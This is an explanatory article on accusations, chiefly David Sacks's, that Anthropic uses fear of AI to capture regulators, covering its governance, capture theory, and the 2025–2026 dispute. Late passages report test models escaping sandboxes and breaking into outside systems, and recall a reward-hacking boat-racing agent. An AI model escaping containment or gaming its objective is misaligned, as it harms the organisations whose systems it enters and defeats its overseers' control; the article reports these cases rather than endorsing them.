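# Anthropic and the charge of fear-driven regulatory capture

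## Anthropic and the meaning of regulatory capture

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can write, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021 after disagreements over safety at OpenAI. They included Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, now president. The strongest versions of Claude are frontier models, meaning they are at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

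Anthropic holds that the technology it sells may be among the most dangerous ever made. It describes building that technology anyway as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. On the web page for its share offering, Anthropic describes itself as "dedicated to securing its benefits and mitigating its risks." The bet ties the company's mission to its business, because staying at the frontier requires money for chips and researchers, which must come from customers and investors.

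Anthropic also asks governments to regulate frontier AI. In October 2025 the White House AI adviser, David Sacks, accused it of using fear to capture its regulators, and others have since repeated the charge on new grounds. Some of the suspicion comes from people who want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, criticised Donald Trump for seeing no need for rules, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. To judge the charge, readers need to know who runs the company, who stands to profit from it, and what "capture" means.

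### Who controls the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must weigh more than profit. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The wording doesn't rank the three, so a board could plausibly comply whether it backed a rule that made the company money or one that cost it money.

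The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats and elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic states that the trustees hold no equity in the company and take no share of its profits. In late October 2026 the Trust had four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs it; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

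Anthropic completed its stock market listing on November 20, 2026, at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). The listing gave the founders a special vote, which they hold through a jointly owned company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
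| A | Public investors; the founders own some too | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F (one share) | The seven founders' joint company | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the Trust does not choose | No |
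| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The Trust picks most of the board, the founders in practice pick the rest, and outside shareholders can decide very little. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to cast the Class F vote, the vote follows the split among Class A holders. The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the joint company for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers.

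It is harder to say how secure the Trust is against the people it oversees. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, advisers on the Trust's design described a stockholder supermajority as a check on the trustees and called the arrangement "a kind of modest experiment." Shortly before the listing, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement is not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the offering documents that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust, and that the trustees will take charge only when enough founders have left.

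This structure has only a limited bearing on the capture charge. It shields management from investors who might want the company to chase favourable rules, but it leaves lobbying in the hands of executives. The trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Those executives still have an ordinary commercial motive, even though each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price.

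### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but it has become the standard reference for the idea.

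Stigler argued that an industry may prefer rules to cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who take a share of it, while a limit on entry keeps the benefit with existing firms. He also explained why voters let this happen, using an argument that ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson. A small group of producers can organise, lobby and pay for campaigns, while consumers are many, poorly informed and unorganised, so they usually lose.

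The classic case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that decided which airlines could fly which routes in the United States. From its creation in 1938 until Stigler's article in 1971, the board let no new trunk airline (a carrier on the main long-distance routes) start up. In Senate hearings in 1975, Donald Baker, an antitrust official at the Justice Department, blamed the board's broad discretion and how the board had used it. He said regulatory agencies in general had used such discretion to favour the companies they were supposed to regulate. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the board closed in 1985.

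Stigler was willing to infer a rule's purpose from its effects, concluding that it was meant for whoever gained from it. A later critic in ProMarket thought he overclaimed. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, go further and reject the inference itself. Every rule moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They say an industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it consistently or repeatedly turns the rules away from the public interest and toward its own. To prove capture, a critic needs to give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

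This is a severe test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board is probably the American case that comes closest to passing it, and even there they find the proof of intent and action elusive. They concede that so high a bar may miss some real capture, and accept the cost because they believe that false diagnoses are far more common. (Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who wrote a chapter in their volume, later became a trustee of Anthropic's Trust, as Anthropic announced. The book predates the company by seven years.)

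The test also separates capture from ordinary lobbying, which is the attempt to influence policy. A company that wins a rule that serves the public has lobbied successfully but has not achieved capture, even if the rule also helps its sales. Nor has a company that argues for a bad rule and loses, whatever it wanted. Scholars have long quoted an 1892 letter as proof of capture. In it Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that set up the railroads' regulator, because the railroads could make good use of the regulator. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter records a prediction by a man with a stake in the matter, and that someone still has to show that the regulator behaved that way.

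The hardest part of applying the test to AI may be judging what serves the public interest. A safety rule that hurts some small companies might still be worthwhile if frontier models could cause a catastrophe, but it would only do harm if the danger is mostly exaggerated. Sacks and Anthropic's disagreement about the danger is more basic than their disagreement about anyone's motives, and a theory of regulation can't resolve it.

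### Strict rules and weak rules

Stigler had in mind firms that seek regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture. They distinguish it from corrosive capture, in which firms weaken rules or their enforcement at the public's expense. One of their examples is preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national banks and federal thrifts they supervised.

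Sacks accuses Anthropic of entry-barrier capture, in which it seeks strict rules that others cannot afford to follow. The corrosive version of the charge would be that Anthropic wants mild rules, ideally federal ones, to protect it from harsher state laws. Evidence for one accusation often counts against the other. Support for a demanding state bill fits the entry-barrier charge and counts against the corrosive one, while a request to soften the bill does the reverse. A single law could still fit both charges if it created paperwork that only a large company can absorb and also barred states from going further. A critic who alleges both should be able to identify the clauses that would have these effects.

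The two kinds also differ in their politics. Carpenter and Moss note that firms can unite behind deregulation fairly easily because it lowers costs for all of them, whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others. Their definition allows for capture by one part of an industry, but a single AI company seeking an entry barrier should expect a fight with other AI companies, which have their own money and lobbyists. Stigler's organised producers had a much easier opponent in unorganised consumers.

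### The charge as a chain

The accusation against Anthropic joins four claims:

1. Anthropic's warnings make the public and lawmakers afraid of AI.
2. That fear produces rules.
3. The rules burden Anthropic's rivals more than they burden Anthropic.
4. Anthropic gains as a result.

If any of these is false, the charge as stated fails, though a different charge might hold. For instance, a company could use campaign money to get the rules it wants without frightening anybody.

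People worry about AI for many reasons, so a poll that finds them worried is weak evidence that Anthropic's warnings caused the fear. It would be better evidence if lawmakers cited the company's statements as their reason for acting, or if public opinion shifted after those statements. If the worry came first, or came mainly from academics, accidents and other companies, it can't be attributed to Anthropic. A critic's case would also be stronger if Anthropic told lawmakers one thing and investors another. The documents for its share offering allow a rough comparison. Lichtenberg found warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in them, while Mowshowitz thought that they played the danger down quite a lot. Neither observation is strong evidence, because a company writing a prospectus has reason both to disclose risks, which makes it harder for investors to sue over them, and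 to play them down, which helps sell shares.

The drafting history of each law is the useful evidence on whether Anthropic's warnings helped produce it. That history can show who wrote the first version, whether Anthropic had taken a position by then, and whether the text moved toward what the company asked for. Anthropic need not be the sole author, since Carpenter and Moss require only a plausible and appreciable contribution. But if other people drafted a bill for their own reasons and Anthropic endorsed it late, the bill is poor evidence that the company's warnings produce laws.

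Even good rules can favour large companies, because the cost of complying is smaller relative to their means. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose argument Conversable Economist (2022) relays, pointed to drug-safety testing and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose costs large firms bear far more easily than small ones. The details of a rule sometimes show that it was aimed at rivals. Stigler found that in the early 1930s, when railroads were fighting off competition from trucks, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. That difference is hard to explain on grounds of road safety.

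Capture can also take a subtler form, in which a company asks the law to require what it already does. Anthropic has an obvious incentive to do this. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped seeking changes to a federal cotton-dust standard once they had paid to comply with it, presumably because the same expense now deterred newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia or public support for the standard would explain the firms' behavior just as well. An exemption for small developers would count strongly against the claim that such a rule deters start-ups, but the rule might still hurt Anthropic's large competitors more than it hurts Anthropic.

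To count as regulatory capture, a company's gain from the rules must outweigh the customers, contracts and official goodwill it loses by asking for them. The gain must also come from the rules, since a company can grow very fast simply because people like its product.

Much of the public argument is about whether Anthropic believes its own warnings, which probably matters less than either side supposes. A company can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still choose, from several rules that would reduce the risk, the one that suits it best. Anthropic could easily do this without lying. Its founding bet was that the world is safer with the company at the frontier, and anyone who believes that will see a rule that helps keep it there as a public service. Under Stigler's approach, only the effects count, so the belief is irrelevant. Carpenter and Moss require that the industry push "actively and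 knowingly" against the public interest, so for them an honest mistake is not capture, even though it harms the public just as much.

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when special interests have made a regulation worse but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They allow that this can be true even of a rule written wholly to serve an industry. Someone who proved that Anthropic backed a law purely for profit would therefore still have to show that the public would be better off without the law to justify repealing it instead of amending it.

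## The accusation of October 2025 and Anthropic's answer

On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published the text of a talk he had given at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. David Sacks replied the next day, accusing Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. Within a week, a White House adviser, several technology investors and Anthropic's chief executive had joined the argument.

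### Clark's essay

Clark (2025) begins *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* with a childhood memory of fearing that shapes in his dark bedroom were creatures, until he turned on the light and found a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he wrote, people turn on the light and the creatures are real. He called today's systems "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine," and said some people were spending tremendous amounts of money to convince the public otherwise. 404 Media quoted the creature passage in *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* and complained of "tortured analogies."

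Clark used "optimism" to mean confidence that the technology will work. He had watched AI systems gain new abilities over a decade as companies trained them with more computing power, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. He said the systems are grown more than made, which is why their developers don't fully understand them.

Clark gave concrete reasons for his fear. In 2016, when he and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, they wrote about an AI that was learning to play a boat-racing video game. It never finished the race but drove in circles, crashing and setting itself on fire, because that route kept scoring points. Clark sees the same problem in a language model that learns to pursue an imperfect measure of helpfulness. He also cited the system card, or published test report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recorded a jump in signs that the model was aware of its situation. He noted that AI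 systems had begun to write significant pieces of code for the tools that would train their successors, though he said this was not yet self-improving AI.

This evidence is much more modest than the imagery. The boat example shows that a system can pursue the wrong goal, and the system card shows that a model sometimes behaves as if it knows what it is. Neither justifies Clark's line about the pile of clothes, that he is "sure it is coming to life." He said in a preamble that his argument didn't depend on whether the systems are truly self-aware. He was scared because nobody could fully explain or predict what happens inside them. That position is much easier to defend, but most readers were always going to remember the image of the creature instead.

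His requests were mild. He wanted developers to listen to labor groups, religious leaders and the wider public, and he urged the public to force companies to disclose more. For instance, he said people anxious about jobs should demand economic data, and people anxious about misaligned systems (those whose goals depart from what humans want) should demand details about those systems. He wrote "Force us," so the rules would bind Anthropic too, though it already published some of this material. He named no bill and didn't propose licences or limits on who may build AI.

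One passage in Clark's talk helps Sacks's case more than the remarks about creatures do. Clark expected the debate to move from elites to the public, which would make far more drastic policy possible, because "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things." He thought the best course was to tell far more people what AI developers worry about, ask how they feel, and make policy from the answers. This comes close to an Anthropic founder describing the first two links of the chain, from warnings to rules. But he said it in public, and in the same part of the talk he asked his colleagues to spend less time persuading people of their own fears and more time hearing other people's.

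### Sacks's posts and the people who backed him

Sacks wrote on X on October 14 that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem," according to Pietsch's (2025) Bloomberg report, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

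Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) traced the dispute to the White House's support for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic had called the moratorium "too blunt," and after it failed, the company endorsed SB 53, a California bill requiring large developers to publish their safety protocols. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, defended Anthropic against Sacks, who responded by accusing the company of working with Wiener to impose "the Left's vision of AI regulation," according to Market Briefs.

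On October 15 Bloomberg published a column by Dave Lee, Lee (2025), *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Sacks answered it the following day. A CNBC article reposted on Newsio (2025) gives his reply at some length. He denied that the administration was targeting Anthropic, and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for use across the government. Anthropic, he said, had chosen "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration." He had examples:

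- Amodei compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" during the 2024 election, in which he publicly supported Kamala Harris.
- Anthropic ran opinion articles against the moratorium and against parts of the administration's policy on chip exports and the Middle East.
- It hired senior officials from the Biden administration to lead its government relations team.

These examples support the claim that Anthropic's leaders had opposed Trump and some of his policies, but they are poor evidence of regulatory capture. A company that wants favours from a regulator doesn't usually antagonise it, so at the federal level the examples are arguably evidence against the charge. Sacks could reply that Anthropic was courting state lawmakers in Sacramento, but then the charge would depend on the company's record in California, and the warlord remark would add no support.

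Others soon joined in. Sunny Madra, chief operating officer of the chip company Groq, said Anthropic was "causing chaos for the entire industry," Market Briefs reported. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks's posts. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Krishnan attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused safety groups of trying to use their influence in one state to slip in laws for the whole country. His theory differs from Sacks's. If a broad movement of safety groups is behind the state bills, Anthropic is at most one participant, and the movement's other members have no AI models to protect from competition.

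The investor Keith Rabois accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, arguing that if it believed its own rhetoric about safety, it could shut down and lobby afterwards. Anthropic's founding bet, that safety-minded developers should stay at the frontier, is a direct answer, though perhaps not a convincing one. Even if Rabois is right, his argument does not show that any rule favours Anthropic.

### Earlier versions of the charge

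Vice President JD Vance had questioned the motives of companies that ask for regulation before Sacks did. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he suggested that they might simply be trying to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, criticized Anthropic over export controls. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on sales of advanced chips abroad, which would have cost Nvidia revenue. At the start of May 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson responded that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI," as reported in Newsio's *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling tall tales* (2025). Although the statement uses the words "regulators" and "capture," it is about whether the United States can beat China through regulation and doesn't accuse Anthropic of taking over a regulator.

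Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was more personal on June 11, at the VivaTech trade show in Paris. When a reporter asked about Amodei's prediction that AI could automate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it." Huang added that Amodei thought AI too expensive for anybody else to build, and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs, "which explains why they should be the only company building it."

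Huang didn't mention regulators or laws in these remarks. He accused Amodei of wanting a monopoly without quoting anything Amodei had said. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI, and that he wanted a national transparency standard that would also cover Anthropic. In an interview for Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), published at the end of July, Amodei called Huang's account "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard." He said he had always wanted a "race to the top," in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices.

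Nvidia then made the charge of regulatory capture explicitly. A spokesperson told Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. (Open source here means models that anyone can download and run.) OpenAI made a similar criticism in Big Technology's profile, where its spokesperson said the benefits of AI should reach more people than those who call it "too risky for anyone but themselves to develop safely." Huang was later more careful about names. In a July 2026 interview, Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he argued against predictions of doom without naming Anthropic or OpenAI, both Nvidia customers.

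By October 2025 several people had accused Anthropic of something that sounded like capture, but they disagreed about the victims. Vance pointed to future competitors, Nvidia to open-source developers, and Sacks to startups. The rules at issue also differed. An export control on chips and a state law on publishing safety protocols impose costs on quite different companies, so evidence that Anthropic would gain from one does little to show that it would gain from the other.

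### The claims inside the post

Sacks made at least four claims in his two sentences: that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, that it does so as a deliberate strategy, that it is mainly responsible for state AI bills, and that those bills hurt startups. He argued for some claims much more than others.

Sacks's evidence of exaggeration was Clark's essay, to which he was replying, but he didn't identify a false statement in it. The accusation did reflect a real disagreement about the technology. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, describes Sacks as seeing a "goldilocks" situation, with steady progress, plenty of competition, and failed predictions of mass unemployment and human extinction. On that view, Clark's fear looks overdone. Clark replied in effect that it was too early to declare the predictions wrong, since AI might learn to improve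 itself. Neither man could settle this with evidence from the AI of 2025, because they disagreed about what would come next.

Sacks gave the least evidence for his claim that Anthropic was pursuing a deliberate strategy. He produced no internal documents or testimony from former employees, and his examples of hostility to Trump don't show a commercial plan. Albergotti, drawing on long experience of judging corporate spin, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it." That is one journalist's impression, but Sacks gave no better evidence that they were. They could also be sincere and still have a strategy. Clark plainly wanted public concern to shape policy, and the question is whether he wanted that policy for Anthropic's benefit.

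404 Media raised a suspicion that Sacks had not, that frightening talk about AI is self-serving because it makes the companies building it seem more powerful and valuable. This could well be true, but the companies would then gain from customers and investors without needing any regulation, which would be advertising rather than capture. 404 Media added that some of the industry's critics think companies also use this impression to obtain rules that favour incumbents, which is closer to what Sacks alleged.

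Sacks's claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for the state bills had some basis. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium and endorsed SB 53, and it was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly before it passed. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that the company was "single-handedly" the cause of state AI protections, and noted that OpenAI and Meta had also spoken well of the California law. That rebuts a slightly stronger claim than the one Sacks made, since a company can be principally responsible without acting alone. Still, endorsing SB 53 does not show that Anthropic caused it, and one company's support for a California law does not by itself explain a "frenzy" across many states.

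Sacks did not name a startup that had been harmed or give a figure for the damage. He argued more generally that different rules in different states slow innovation and help China. SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is a bad example of a law that crushes small firms. His objection to differing state rules still applies, though, because Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium helped preserve every state's power to regulate AI, including the power to pass laws that exempt nobody.

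### Replies from Clark and Hoffman

Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack "perplexing." According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and expressed its slightly different views in others factually. He thought it "very bizarre" that others weren't doing the same. On SB 53, he said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and had backed the state bill only because the federal government hadn't set one.

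Clark said on X that work with startups had led Anthropic to update its views on regulation and on the importance of a federal standard, according to Gizmodo. He argued that simple rules, with thresholds to protect small companies, could help the whole industry. He compared transparency to the labels on food and medicine, and said early rules of this kind could prevent the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that nuclear power had suffered.

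The nuclear comparison is an awkward defence. Clark says he wants light rules in order to avoid heavy ones, which answers the fear that Anthropic wants to overregulate AI. But the same remark would look suspicious to a critic who suspects corrosive capture, in which a company seeks weak rules to escape strong ones. It doesn't prove corrosive capture, since anyone who thought the nuclear industry had been regulated badly could say the same, whatever their financial interests.

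LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic on October 20. He called it "one of the good guys" and listed it with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among companies trying to deploy AI safely. He wrote that some other labs clearly disregarded safety, and he mentioned bots that "sometimes go full-fascist," which readers took as a reference to Elon Musk's xAI. Hoffman disclosed that Greylock, the venture capital firm where he is a partner, had invested in Anthropic. Newsio's *Anthropic CEO disputes Trump AI czar David Sacks' claims* (2025) notes that he also still held shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's larger rival. His endorsement of the company's character has some bearing on motive, but an investor's word is weak evidence, and he didn't address the state bills or their effect on startups.

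Sacks's answer was mostly about Hoffman, whom he called "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump." Musk replied "Indeed." Sacks then said the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California." On October 14 he had accused the company of shaping rules for its own advantage, but now he was accusing it of covertly advancing a political ideology. A company could do both, but it could also do either without the other.

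### Amodei's statement of October 21

The next day Amodei (2025) published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* to correct what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company's positions, without naming Sacks. He opened by agreeing with Vance that AI policy should maximise the good applications and minimise the harmful ones, and said that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. The statement has sections on the Trump administration, a national AI standard, and political bias in AI models.

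| Complaint | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is hostile to the administration | It had a two-year, $200 million defence agreement, offered Claude to federal agencies for $1, and worked on classified networks. It praised Trump's AI Action Plan, and Amodei attended an energy summit with him. |
| It hires Democrats | It hires from both parties, and its advisory council includes senior former Trump officials. |
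| It fought the moratorium | It objected to one provision of a large bill because that provision blocked state action without a federal alternative. The Senate rejected it 99–1. |
| It promotes state regulation | It prefers a federal standard and had proposed one, but AI moves too fast to wait for Congress. |
| It harms startups | SB 53 exempts smaller companies, and Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. Tens of thousands of startups are its customers. |
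| State rules help China win | Selling advanced chips to China is the greater danger. Anthropic gives up revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. |
| Its models are "woke" | A Manhattan Institute study found Claude less biased than most major rivals, and a Stanford study of users' perceptions gave no reason to single it out. |

Amodei's answer was strongest on the charge of hostility to the administration, because he could cite contracts and public events. His account of policy disagreements was less complete. The moratorium may have been the only provision of that bill he opposed, but Sacks had also listed chip exports, and Amodei repeated his disagreement on chips in the statement. He did not mention the warlord comparison or his support for Harris.

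Anthropic had a good answer to part of the charge about startups. It sells its models to young companies that build products on them, so ruining those companies would hurt its own sales. But this argument doesn't cover startups that want to train their own frontier models and compete with Claude, which are the companies an entry barrier would be meant to stop. Anthropic's better defence there is that SB 53 exempts them, though only until they grow past the threshold.

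Amodei hardly addressed the accusation of fear-mongering. He didn't mention Clark or the essay, or use the phrase "regulatory capture." He said that Anthropic speaks honestly about risks and benefits, but he didn't argue that its warnings were accurate or proportionate. He defended the company's support for one state bill without saying how much it had contributed to state bills in general. As evidence of its motives, he cited its public benefit mission and gave a general assurance that there are products it will not build "even if they would make money," which Sacks had no reason to accept.

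In the section on bias, Amodei answered the "woke AI" post rather than the original charge. His evidence was reasonable but limited. The Manhattan Institute is a conservative think tank with no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, but its January study had tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. For Anthropic's newest models, Amodei relied on the company's own system cards.

Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) judged that the company was doing damage control while keeping the positions it had always held. 404 Media thought Amodei was grovelling to Trump and trying to calm investors. Both could be right, since Amodei gave up no policy position in the statement but put the friendliest facts first. He also closed by quoting Vance, who eight months earlier had suggested that companies asking for regulation wanted to crush their competitors.

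### How Sacks restated the charge in 2026

The statement didn't persuade Sacks, but he later changed his account of what Anthropic wanted. On the All-In podcast on March 27, 2026, after he had left his post as AI adviser and become co-chair of the president's science and technology council, he said the company sought a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models." Under such a regime, developers would need federal permission to release a new model, and chipmakers would need it to sell their processors anywhere in the world. That goes far beyond anything Clark requested in his essay or Amodei in his statement, and it places the supposed capture in the federal government instead of the states.

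By August Sacks was again describing Amodei's strategy as regulatory capture, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He was responding to the investor Gavin Baker, who said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." Baker's account is second-hand, and it resembles the belief Huang had attributed to Amodei a year earlier. Even if Amodei said it, predicting that his company will outgrow all others is different from asking the government to make that happen.

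In the March podcast, Sacks had also conceded that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a desire to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. The concession doesn't affect the charge of capture under Stigler's approach, but it weakens the charge considerably under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which doesn't count an honest mistake as capture.

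## Whether Anthropic's warnings produced the state bills

Sacks claimed in his post that Anthropic exaggerated the danger and that it was principally responsible for the state bills. These two claims need separate evidence, because whether a warning is accurate doesn't determine whether lawmakers act on it. Sacks could have had in mind Amodei's forecast about office jobs as well as Clark's essay, but not Anthropic's report on AI-run cyberattacks or its two long papers of 2026, which came out after his post.

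### The forecast about office jobs

In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, a forecast Huang disputed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported the forecast, along with Amodei's complaint that companies and governments were "sugar-coating" what was coming.

Nothing like this had happened by the end of the first year. US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. He found that unemployment had not worsened more for workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than for workers in less exposed jobs. He did find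 weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs. He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027.

The forecast runs until May 2030, so it could still come true, but the early end of the range looks badly wrong. Amodei's later statements make it harder to hold him to any one prediction. In May 2026 he said that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people would expand the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. A month later he said that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. Critics who think he exaggerates can fairly point to this record, but it is weak evidence of a coordinated scare campaign, since Anthropic's head of economics publicly contradicted the most frightening version of the forecast.

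### The two papers of 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei warned about what he calls powerful AI and wrote that he wanted to "jolt people awake." Powerful AI, as he defines it, is a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. He thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. He feared that such systems might pursue goals of their own, help terrorists, let a dictator or company seize power, or cause mass unemployment.

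He also said that nothing in the essay was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood," and he rejected the argument that AI will inevitably seek power. He asked for limited rules that impose the least burden necessary, with stronger ones only if stronger evidence appears.

Amodei's timeline can't be judged before 2028, but there is already some evidence on his claim that AI systems are hard to control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew which models were responsible. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its own models had escaped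 a test environment and entered outside organizations' systems, as CFO Dive reported. OpenAI had deliberately weakened its models' refusals for the test, and neither case shows an AI trying to overthrow people. But in both cases models did things their developers did not intend, which was the more moderate part of Amodei's warning.

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a paper by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successor. Favaro and Clark wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Their best outside evidence came from METR, an independent evaluator that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long a skilled human would need. The doubling time for that length had fallen from seven months to about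 four. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure.

The evidence from inside the company is weaker, and Favaro and Clark disclosed most of the reasons:

- Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, with Claude writing most of it. The paper describes this as "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.
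- The median answer in a survey of 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate such gains.
- Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than Anthropic's researchers in 64 percent of test cases, according to another copy of Claude that acted as judge. Anthropic had picked cases in which the researcher went astray. When the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

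These results support a claim that AI is speeding up AI research. They can't show whether AI will eventually do the research alone, and the paper gives no date for that.

Others made Anthropic's warning sound more drastic than it was. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) said in its headline that the company was urging a global pause. But Anthropic had written that the world should have the option of a pause, and that it expected to join one if other leading developers verifiably stopped too. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) argued that the company had understated the risks. But Goldstein put the breakthrough "perhaps two years away," an estimate Anthropic's paper does not make. He also misread an experiment in which Claude made a small training program run 52 times faster, taking it to mean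 that Claude itself ran 52 times faster. OpenAI, too, had described self-improving AI as potentially dangerous in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

### The cyberattack report and LeCun's accusation

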